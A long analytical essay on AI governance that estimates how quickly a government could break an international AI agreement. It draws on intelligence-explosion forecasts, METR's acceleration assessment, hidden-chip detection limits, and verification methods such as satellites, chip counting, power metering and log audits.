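If hardware and software together normally improve AI's effective compute tenfold a year, a thousandfold gain equals three years of ordinary progress. With r at 1.2, a developer could make that gain in six months or in about three years, depending entirely on how much experiments slow the research.

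Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, argue that past returns to AI research are high enough for the loop of AI improving AI to overcome diminishing returns. They find possible ways around two obstacles, the cost of experiments and the months it takes to train a new model from scratch. For example, a developer could save training time by improving an existing model or using more efficient algorithms.

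Davidson and a co-author then estimated the size of the explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They simulated many futures with different values for three unknowns: the initial speed-up from automating research (2 to 32 times), r (0.4 to 3.6) and the distance to the physical limits of software efficiency (6 to 16 factors of ten). They estimated about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten years of progress in that time.

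These percentages are based on judgement. The estimate of the distance to the limits, for instance, came from asking various people to guess how far software could improve. Davidson later conceded that the range was much too narrow and a wider one would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Wider ranges for the other two unknowns could just as easily make a slow outcome more likely.

### Evidence from inside the developers

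Until 2026 nobody outside the companies could check whether the loop had started. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

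The public evidence does not fully support this conclusion. Including other developers' models reduces the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4, and different choices in the analysis give results from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions include METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration mainly to AI, so outsiders have to trust METR on the most important point.

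Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated what it would take to double the pace of AI progress, which comes from better software and growing compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. If labour and compute matter equally in research, researchers' effective labour must rise by roughly the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty in the speed-up, Cotra estimates that effective labour must rise four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten times because faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

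The staff's number gives an estimate of a. If twelve times the labour makes software improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, a is about 0.4, so progress would accelerate only if r exceeded about 2.5, which is towards the upper end of the range Davidson considered. But people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If the true speed-up is fivefold, a is about 0.6 and r needs to exceed only about 1.6 or 1.7. The doubled pace that alarmed many forecasters is therefore compatible with either a loop that accelerates or one that fades.

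Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches a similar view for different reasons. Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in its compute, which rules out the strongest version of the claim that compute is a bottleneck. A bottleneck could still appear later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers without more chips might never find them. Davidson now thinks that full automation will come sooner, but says that whether an explosion follows "could go either way". Even without one, he expects automated research to make progress two to three times faster, so three years of ordinary progress would take 12 to 18 months.

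OpenAI's models show another sign of acceleration. The company measured how well 13 of its models, before fine-tuning, predicted text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the previous four years. But a data set from one company's code is narrow evidence, and larger training runs could produce the same pattern without any help from AI researchers.

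### The time-horizon trend

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. A model with a 10-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 10 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November that the horizon on mainly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that pace continued, the horizon on such tasks would reach a working month by about September 2027 and a working year by about September 2028.

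The doubling time is fairly reliable for METR's tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which is a little over four months of progress at the current pace.

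The trend is less useful for estimating breakout time, because nobody knows which time horizon would amount to a decisive capability. Even for automated coding, a much lower bar, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the horizon needed for automated coding, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because a new model impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Equal proportional increases in the horizon also aren't equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

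### Forecasts of the takeoff

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario, illustrates how forecasters get from automated research to superintelligence within months. It estimates how long human researchers would need for each step, then divides by the speed-up from AI. The estimates are 19 years to turn a superhuman AI researcher into a vastly better one, and another 95 to reach an AI better than humans at every mental task. With AI making research 25 times faster at the start, 250 times in the middle and 2,000 times at the end, the two steps together take four or five months. Nobody has data on either estimate, and if both are five times too low, the two steps would take about two years.

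METR's assessment persuaded the group that automation was closer than it had thought. In August, even Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest forecasts, had given a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that by 10 November the whole group thought it would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that an AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65%, which implies that it might follow the superhuman researcher within months. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

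The forecast moved this far because of one partly redacted assessment, and it could move back just as quickly. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November, so the model was missing something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher that would still work under human supervision.

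### The case for a slower advantage

Critics of these forecasts first point out that a developer can train a model on coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, but cannot so easily train it to choose a research direction, where success takes months to show and people may disagree about it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration since 2024 but cautions that it may not extend to work that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tried tasks that need judgement, and that its researchers considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful. If people still have to supply the judgement, they limit the speed of the loop however fast the models write code.

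Records of real work inside AI companies also suggest that benchmarks overstate what models can do. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such records with the task lengths that the same models should be able to handle according to their benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the benchmark figures were 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's.

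At METR's doubling time, a 33-fold gap corresponds to 18 months of progress. If the gap stayed constant, Naam's correction would delay automation by about 18 months without changing the speed of progress. But he also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October, which would make the delay grow over time. Some of the gap may come from tasks in the companies' records that nobody could have completed. The records also don't cover Anthropic, where METR found its evidence of acceleration.

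*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates the invention of AI methods from the building of useful applications and from their adoption. It argues that adoption is limited by how fast people, organisations and laws can change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they first had to change their layout and way of working. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, because safety has to be shown in use. On this view, even a much better model changes the world over decades, and competitors have time to copy it. The paper also distinguishes intelligence from power, since a model that is more intelligent than any general may still have no military forces.

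Several of the people Pruet and colleagues interviewed considered armed forces' adoption of AI the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". Sensors, missiles and drones also need factories, tests and trained crews, and AI can speed up design much more easily than building and testing.

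The argument is less convincing for a government that has already decided to break an agreement. It can ignore the liability rules and professional caution that hold back hospitals or banks, and it needs only a few organisations to use the model. Cyberattacks need no new factories, so a model that found weaknesses in a rival's power grids or military networks would be useful within days, and thousands of copies could work at once. But defenders can repair their software, and a cyberattack is unlikely to disable every missile submarine. Even a large advantage in software alone might not be decisive against a nuclear-armed rival.

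### Eight months to eighteen years

For a developer with enough compute to train a leading model, breakout time has three parts: the time to get from today's models to automated AI research, from there to a large lead, and from that lead to power. The table defines a large lead as three years of ordinary progress, which is an arbitrary threshold. It also assumes that the other parties make no progress because they are keeping to the agreement.

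| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| From today's models to automated AI research | 3 months | 12 months | 5 years |
| From automated research to a three-year lead | 4 months | 12 months | 3 years |
| From the lead to usable power | 1 month | 6 months | 10 years |
| Total | 8 months | 2½ years | 18 years |

The fast case uses the AI Futures Project's earliest date for automation and the takeoff in *AI 2027*, and assumes that cyber operations are enough for a decisive advantage. In the middle case, automation arrives at the end of 2027, progress then becomes three times as fast, and the military needs six months to put the models to use. The slow case combines late automation with a feedback loop slowed by the need to run experiments, and the violator still has to build weapons. This case takes ten years, which is short by the standards of *AI as Normal Technology*.

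The last step accounts for most of the range in total time. If the fast case required ten years of building weapons instead of one month of cyber operations, the total would rise to more than ten and a half years. Slowing only the takeoff to three years would raise the total to a little over three years, and slowing only automation to five years would raise it to about five and a half. Whether software alone can give a decisive advantage therefore matters more than the dispute over the intelligence explosion, but forecasters have studied the software question far less.

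Negotiators can mainly influence the first row. An agreement that stopped development just short of automated research would leave a violator only the other two steps, which take five months in the fast case and 18 months in the middle case. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% had left it in a similar position. The figures assume a full set of frontier data centres. A project using a small hidden stock of chips would take longer, while a violator that stole the weights of an advanced model could skip part of the work.

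## A secret AI project on hidden chips

Suppose a government signs an agreement limiting AI training and declares most of its AI chips, but hides 100,000 H100-equivalents. It uses them at a secret site to train models that the agreement forbids. The previous section's estimates of eight months to 18 years assumed a full set of frontier data centres, so this project would need longer. It would also have to keep its chips, building and staff hidden the whole time.

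| Stage | Rough duration | Signs that outsiders could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring chips | About a year, mostly before the agreement takes effect | Gaps in sales records, smuggling |
| Building a site | Four months in an existing building, perhaps three years underground | Excavation, cooling equipment, generators, contractors |
| Training a model | One to twelve months | Heat, electricity use |
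| Improving it | Two years to several decades | Staff who talk, intercepted messages, models with unexplained abilities |

### From hidden chips to a trained model

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025 in breach of American export controls, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. A government can hide its own chips more easily than smugglers can, since it controls the customs officers and many of the records.

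Most of this preparation can happen before the agreement takes effect, while it is still legal to keep chips unrecorded. The violation begins with the false declaration, when the chips are already in storage. Wohlstetter had the same worry about plutonium stockpiles.

A large data centre can be built quickly. Elon Musk's company xAI said that in 2024 it took 122 days to turn a disused factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips. A secret site would probably take longer, especially underground. Iran's underground plant at Fordow still had no centrifuges about three years after work resumed there in 2006. A secret site would also need a lot of electricity. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the power draw of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips as about 130 megawatts. It notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers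 produce at least that much, so a government might be able to power the site without using the public grid.

Analysts can follow construction closely by satellite if they know where to look. Epoch AI uses free images to date when land was cleared and roofs were finished, and sharper ones to count cooling units. But if the government finished the site before signing the agreement, there would be no construction left to see. Outsiders would then lack the safety margin that years of construction gave them in the nuclear cases.

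Training comes next. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that training runs have been getting longer by about 1.4 times a year. On that trend frontier runs would last a full year by around 2029, which implies four or five months in 2026. Developers seldom gain by going much longer, because chips and algorithms keep improving and a run that starts later can overtake one that is already under way. If those improvements compound at a rate g, a run of T years that must finish on a fixed date delivers effective compute proportional to

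T × exp(−gT),

which is largest when T = 1/g. The compute needed for a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. That makes g about 1.1 and the best length 11 months. If electricity is the limit and chips also do 1.6 times as much per watt each year, the best length falls below eight months. Epoch AI's main analysis of the longest useful run likewise allows for progress in both hardware and software.

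A covert project gets no new chips, and the agreement might also slow algorithmic progress, so the project has more reason to start training early and continue for longer. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by only a third each year, the best length for a training run would be two and a half years. In that time, 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. That is a large run by 2026 standards, but developers elsewhere have been scaling up quickly. In late 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years, which is 25 times the hidden stock of chips.

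### What satellites can see

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be to escape detection. The best clue is the cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as the site shrinks.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Sites that look or consume alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres of at least this size worldwide |
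| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | Up to 30,000 data centres, and many other buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of businesses in the United States alone |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers stand on 43% of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres but on only 3% of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of them is suspicious. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive features.

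The 10 MW limit comes from a test of Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Four misses also don't prove that small sites are undetectable, since a program that detects half of them would miss all four one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit depends on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

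The conversion from megawatts to chips is also getting out of date. A 10 MW site holds 10,000 H100-equivalents only if it uses H100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. If performance per watt keeps improving 1.6-fold a year, a 10 MW site with chips four years newer would hold about 65,000. A satellite that finds every 10 MW site could then miss a project more than half as large as the one in this example.

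All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could confidently rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Electricity records are little help if the site generates its own power or the utility won't share them. Spy planes need access to the airspace. Vibration sensors can work on underground sites, but they have to be nearby, so they can confirm a suspicion but can't search a whole country. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the building.

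### Counting the chips

Counting chips may be easier than finding buildings, because few companies make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the most advanced ones, and only three firms produce the special memory they need. If every new chip went straight from the factory to a monitored data centre, a hidden stock could not grow, and inspectors would only have to search for chips sold before the agreement.

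That search would start with millions of chips unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch's researchers traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, they attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Further work could probably trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten take that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, and it is about ten times the size of the project in this example. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres locates just 15% of the chips.

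Estimates of a country's total computing power are not accurate enough to expose a project of this size. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates for China. Adding up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented foreign computing gives about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, while estimating how much China's AI companies need gives about 2.8 million. These totals are impressively close, though the second involves more guesswork. Even so, the difference of 100,000 H100-equivalents is large enough to hide the project's entire stock of chips.

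Inspectors with access to factory records and serial numbers could count chips much more accurately than outside researchers. Even so, an error of 1% in a worldwide inventory of 20.2 million chips would be about 200,000 chips. The IAEA has a similar problem at large nuclear plants, where small measurement errors can add up to enough material for a bomb, but chips are easier to move than a nuclear plant.

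### Staff who might talk

Informants can expose a secret project however small its sites are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) argues that whistleblower programmes could work even if a developer spread training over many small clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects. It suggests anonymous channels, asylum for informants and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. A defector helped to expose Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment programme, and photographs from inside the building at Al Kibar confirmed that it was a reactor.

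Scher also proposes interviews with researchers and short-notice inspections of suspicious places. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand such inspections, but none has ever used it. The number of people to watch is manageable as long as humans do the research, since probably only tens of thousands have the skills to advance frontier AI.

AI projects may soon become easier to keep secret. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that AI workers would keep secrets much better than human workers. A developer can record everything AI systems do, erase their memories and prevent them from contacting anyone outside. A small group of scientists could then direct thousands of AI workers without telling most other employees what the project was for.

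Suppose that each person who knows the secret has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in any given year. The average time to the first leak would then be one year if 1,000 people know and 20 years if 50 do. The 0.1% is only an illustration, but whatever the chance per person, halving the number of people doubles the average delay.

The argument is weaker when the site itself must stay secret than when a company wants to hide what it does in a well-known data centre. A secret site needs people to divert the chips, install the cooling, repair the machines and guard the doors. They may not understand the research, but an electrician can still report an undeclared hall full of AI chips. A whistleblower would also need evidence. According to the essay, people could easily dismiss an employee's account of an extraordinary model as hype. One reader replied that only internal records or the model's own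 work would be convincing. A report of a hidden site's location is easier to check.

### Little evidence on timing

Most of this research estimates what outsiders could find, but very little of it estimates how soon they could find it. Koopmanschap and Barten treat each site as either detectable or not, and their analysis ends at detection.

The smuggling figures allow a crude estimate of the detection delay. If 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China by the end of 2025, investigators had found evidence of about 45% of them. If those chips had been there for a year on average and the rate of discovery was constant, the mean delay was about 20 months. If the true total was 1.6 million, the mean was almost five years under the same assumptions. Evidence that somebody smuggled a chip may not reveal where it went. But a large project needs many shipments, and one exposed shipment could lead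 investigators to the others, so they might detect the project sooner than they would detect an average chip.

### A project with a thirtieth of the compute

The most detailed attempt to estimate breakout time is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), a recommendation in the form of a scenario, which the group calls Plan A. In it, the United States and China agree to put their AI chips in data centres that both can monitor, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, reports that the two governments could locate an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the other 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage.

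The scenario's supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the agreement. It estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (its 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The blog's 1.5% is therefore close to the pessimistic end of the range. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. In the branch of the scenario about a covert project, that project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a thirtieth of what a leading company had before the agreement.

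Having little compute slows the project because it limits both the size of the models the project can train and the research that would improve them. With a thirtieth of the compute, the project can run about a thirtieth as many experiments and AI workers.

The table below takes the time to a three-year lead from the previous section's fast and middle cases, with and without the time needed to automate research first. If a thirtieth of the compute makes research 30 times slower, each of these periods is 30 times longer. But large companies duplicate work and try many ideas of little value, so a smaller project might slow down less. If the pace of research is proportional to the square root of compute, research is only 5.5 times slower.

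| | Frontier compute | Research 30 times slower | Research 5.5 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast case, starting before automation | 7 months | 17½ years | 3 years |
| Fast case, starting after automation | 4 months | 10 years | 22 months |
| Middle case, starting before automation | 2 years | 60 years | 11 years |
| Middle case, starting after automation | 1 year | 30 years | 5½ years |

The decade in Plan A is therefore plausible but not cautious. It holds in most of the table, but fails badly if small projects are more efficient than large ones and AI can already do the research. In a more reassuring model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), AI time horizons grow in proportion to the growth of compute. Taken literally, this implies that a project with a fixed stock of chips would stop progressing. But the model assumes there is no software intelligence explosion, so it can't be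 used to rule one out in a covert project.

Members of the AI Futures Project estimate about a 10% chance that the covert project in their scenario would build AI that matches top human experts before 2040 without anyone noticing. If the project needed ten years and only discovery could stop it, this would imply a mean detection delay of 4.3 years, close to the five-year average for the secret nuclear plants. The delay consistent with their estimate is probably longer, because some projects would be too slow to succeed by 2040 even if nobody discovered them.

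If detection takes five years on average and the response takes six months, the formula from the first section gives an 85% chance of stopping a ten-year project in time, and a 23% chance for a 22-month project. The group gives the agreement about a 50% chance of collapsing over the same period, and considers this a bigger danger than an undiscovered project.

### What would shorten the decade

Leaked algorithms would help a covert project most at the start. The project could use any published method, but it couldn't use chips held by other countries. If legal research kept cutting the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, and the project obtained every improvement, a project with a thirtieth of the pre-agreement frontier's compute could match that frontier's abilities after about three years. If the agreement slowed the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, this would take more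 than eight years. Plan A is therefore designed to get most of its progress from adding monitored chips and to limit algorithmic improvement.

Small projects may gain less from leaks than this suggests. Epoch AI points out that the most valuable methods behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, work best at large scale. But good methods can still save a lot of compute. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, against about 31 million for Meta's Llama 3.1. A site with 1,000 such chips, too small for Clymer's program to recognise, could have trained DeepSeek-V3 in less than four months but would have needed three and a half years to train Llama 3.1.

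Followers might also need fewer experiments, since they already know what works. Epoch AI looked for this in the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax devoted more of its research compute to final training runs than a leading company would, but Z.ai did not, so the evidence is inconclusive.

Even if the project made no discoveries of its own, the compute it needs would eventually fall too low to detect. If compute needs fell threefold each year, work that takes 10,000 H100-equivalents today would take 1,000 in about two years and 100 in a little over four. The project would then fit in a shipping container instead of needing a site that satellites can find. Astral Codex Ten concedes that once ordinary academic hardware can train a dangerous model, an agreement between governments that don't trust each other becomes impossible.

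Banning research would slow the decline in compute needs, but a ban is hard to verify. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of them. He knows of no method that could reliably find clusters that small. He still expects a legal ban to cut worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people and companies obey the law, though he calls this speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold reduction in compute needs would take 42 years instead of four. If progress were instead proportional to the square root of effort, the same reduction would take 13 years.

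A single discovery could also bring as much progress as many years of research. One critic of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought researchers would probably find a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. The group replies that people have long tried and failed to imitate the brain's efficiency, so a sudden leap on little compute is unlikely. Those failures are weaker evidence now that AI systems do a growing share of the research.

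An agreement that starts late is the most immediate threat to the estimate. Plan A begins about a year before AI can automate coding, and the group considers covert projects much more worrying if the plan begins later. In the table above, starting after research is automated shortens the breakout time from 17½ years to ten, or from three years to 22 months. In the scenario, the agreement begins around 2029. But the same forecasters now expect automated research in 2027, so that agreement would come too late for their July estimate to apply.

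The later an agreement starts, the more chips a given percentage represents. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total stock grows equally fast, hiding 1% of it two years later yields about six times as much compute. Once the agreement is in force, the same growth puts the cheater further behind, because monitored data centres expand and the hidden stock does not.

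### Where a treaty sets the cap

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Further training of an existing model could use no more than 10²³ operations. No one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, together outside a monitored site. Some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, took more training than the 10²⁴ limit would allow.

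Other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's review set the cap at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach each cap if, as in the previous section, each H100-equivalent does useful work at about 40% of its maximum speed.

| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 9½ months | 8 years | 790 years |
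| 1,000 | 1 month | 9½ months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9½ months |

Satellites could help enforce a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, since only a very large site could exceed it within a year, but they could do little to enforce a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 H100-equivalents in an ordinary-looking building would exceed in a month. The smallest site that satellites can reliably find is more than 600 times larger than the draft treaty's cluster limit, so enforcing that limit would depend almost entirely on counting chips and on informants.

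The low cap also lengthens breakout time. Training a model with slightly more than 10²⁴ operations would be a violation, but the model would be far from a decisive capability, so inspectors would have years to discover the project before it became dangerous. The 3.67% limit on Iran's enrichment worked the same way. With a cap of 10²⁷, a government could lawfully train far more capable models, so its breakout time would be shorter if it decided to cheat.

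The limit of 16 chips protects some of the treaty's caps better than others. A cluster of that size would need five years to exceed the cap on new models, but only about six months to exceed the cap on further training of an existing one. The five years would also shrink if the compute needed to train a given model kept falling threefold a year. In a little over four years, the same cluster could then train in 18 days a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today. Scher and colleagues therefore combine the caps with a ban on research into better algorithms, and allow the treaty's technical body to lower the caps immediately in an emergency, subject to American and Chinese approval after 30 days.

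## Breaking an AI agreement with declared data centres

A government could train a forbidden model on chips it has declared, rather than on hidden ones, much as Iran could have made weapons-grade uranium at Natanz, a plant inspectors already knew about. The building is finished, the power is connected and the chips are lawful, so the government would only have to change what the chips are used for.

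The declared stock is also far larger than anything a government could hide. The AI Futures Project's scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a Forethought essay by Tom Davidson, puts the shares before the agreement at 80% for the United States and 8% for China. On those figures, China would have 16 million H100-equivalents, 160 times as many as the hidden project in the previous section, and the United States would have 160 million, 1,600 times as many.

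### From a treaty limit to a number of days

Suppose the agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁷ operations, the highest of the caps considered so far, and a government breaks it at a declared site with one million H100-equivalents. Each does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the run reaches the limit after

10²⁷ / (10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 29 days.

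Baker and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that developers commonly reach about 50% of a chip's maximum speed. Using that figure instead of the 40% assumed here would cut the time to 23 days.

The size of the site is an assumption too. For comparison, Google had roughly three million H100-equivalents across all its sites in late 2025, according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*

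| H100-equivalents | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations | 10²⁸ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (the hidden project) | 3 days | 9½ months | 8 years |
| 1 million (one declared site) | 7 hours | 29 days | 9½ months |
| 3 million (Google in late 2025) | 2 hours | 10 days | 3 months |
| 16 million (China in the 2029 scenario) | 26 minutes | 2 days | 18 days |

The last row would require a country to use all its data centres for a single training run. That is hard today, but *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately assumes that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss.

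A decisive capability would take longer to reach. The earlier estimates were five months in the fast case and 18 months in the middle case, assuming the agreement had stopped development just short of automated research. Inspectors have about 29 days to stop the forbidden run itself at the example site, but several months if they only need to prevent a decisive advantage.

### Leaving the agreement openly

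A government could also renounce the agreement, expel the inspectors and use every chip for the forbidden project. The detection delay would then be close to zero. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so that other governments don't have to wait for proof of what the chips are doing.

They would still have to respond within the breakout time, which leaves five months in the fast case. The 2015 Iran deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions would have taken about half of that, and the sanctions would then have needed more time to do any harm.

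Misusing a declared data centre secretly gives the violator more time before anyone reacts than breaking the agreement openly, but less compute. The violator has to appear convincingly to be doing lawful work, and it can divert only as many chips as inspectors would not notice.

### How soon each check would reveal misuse

Nobody has measured these delays, because no government has installed the full set of checks. The table gives rough estimates based on how each check works.

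| Check | What it would reveal | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Missing chips, tampering, new equipment | Minutes with live cameras, otherwise until the next visit |
| Power and network measurements | More computing than the declared work explains | Days to weeks, for collecting and analysing the readings |
| Rerunning samples of declared work | Results that the declared program does not produce | Days to months, depending on how often inspectors take samples |
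| Audits of stored logs | Past misuse that other checks missed | Up to the interval between audits |

Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. This would stop a government from moving chips to a secret site unnoticed. But a camera shows only that a rack of chips is running, so it can't distinguish forbidden training from permitted training.

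Inspectors can use power meters to estimate how much computing a site did and compare it with what the declared work should have needed. If the declared work accounts for only 70% of the total, the operator has to explain the rest. But power use is a poor guide to computation. Baker and colleagues report that chips can run at anything from below 1% to around 90% of their maximum speed, depending on the task and how well engineers have tuned it. Inspectors could assume that honest operators run their chips efficiently, or look for the pattern of power use that each kind of work should produce, but both methods will have a margin of error.

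A 5% margin of error at the example site would leave 50,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for, which would need 19 months to perform 10²⁷ operations. The same margin across China's 16 million H100-equivalents would leave 800,000 unaccounted for, which could perform as many operations in 36 days. Meters accurate enough for one site may therefore be far too inaccurate for a country, however quickly someone reads them.

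Network records help establish what the chips were doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a device on the link between a data centre and the outside world that would timestamp all traffic and compute a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors could later ask the operator to show that the declared work matches the recorded traffic. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* likewise separates collecting evidence from judging it, and proposes that inspectors check random samples on computers with no outside connection. Such records make it hard to falsify past activity, but they can reveal a violation only once somebody checks them.

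One way to check is to repeat some of the work. A developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors pick two neighbouring copies at random, run the declared program on the declared data, and see whether the first copy turns into the second. If a fraction f of the declared work is false and inspectors repeat n pieces of it, the chance of finding at least one false piece is

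1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

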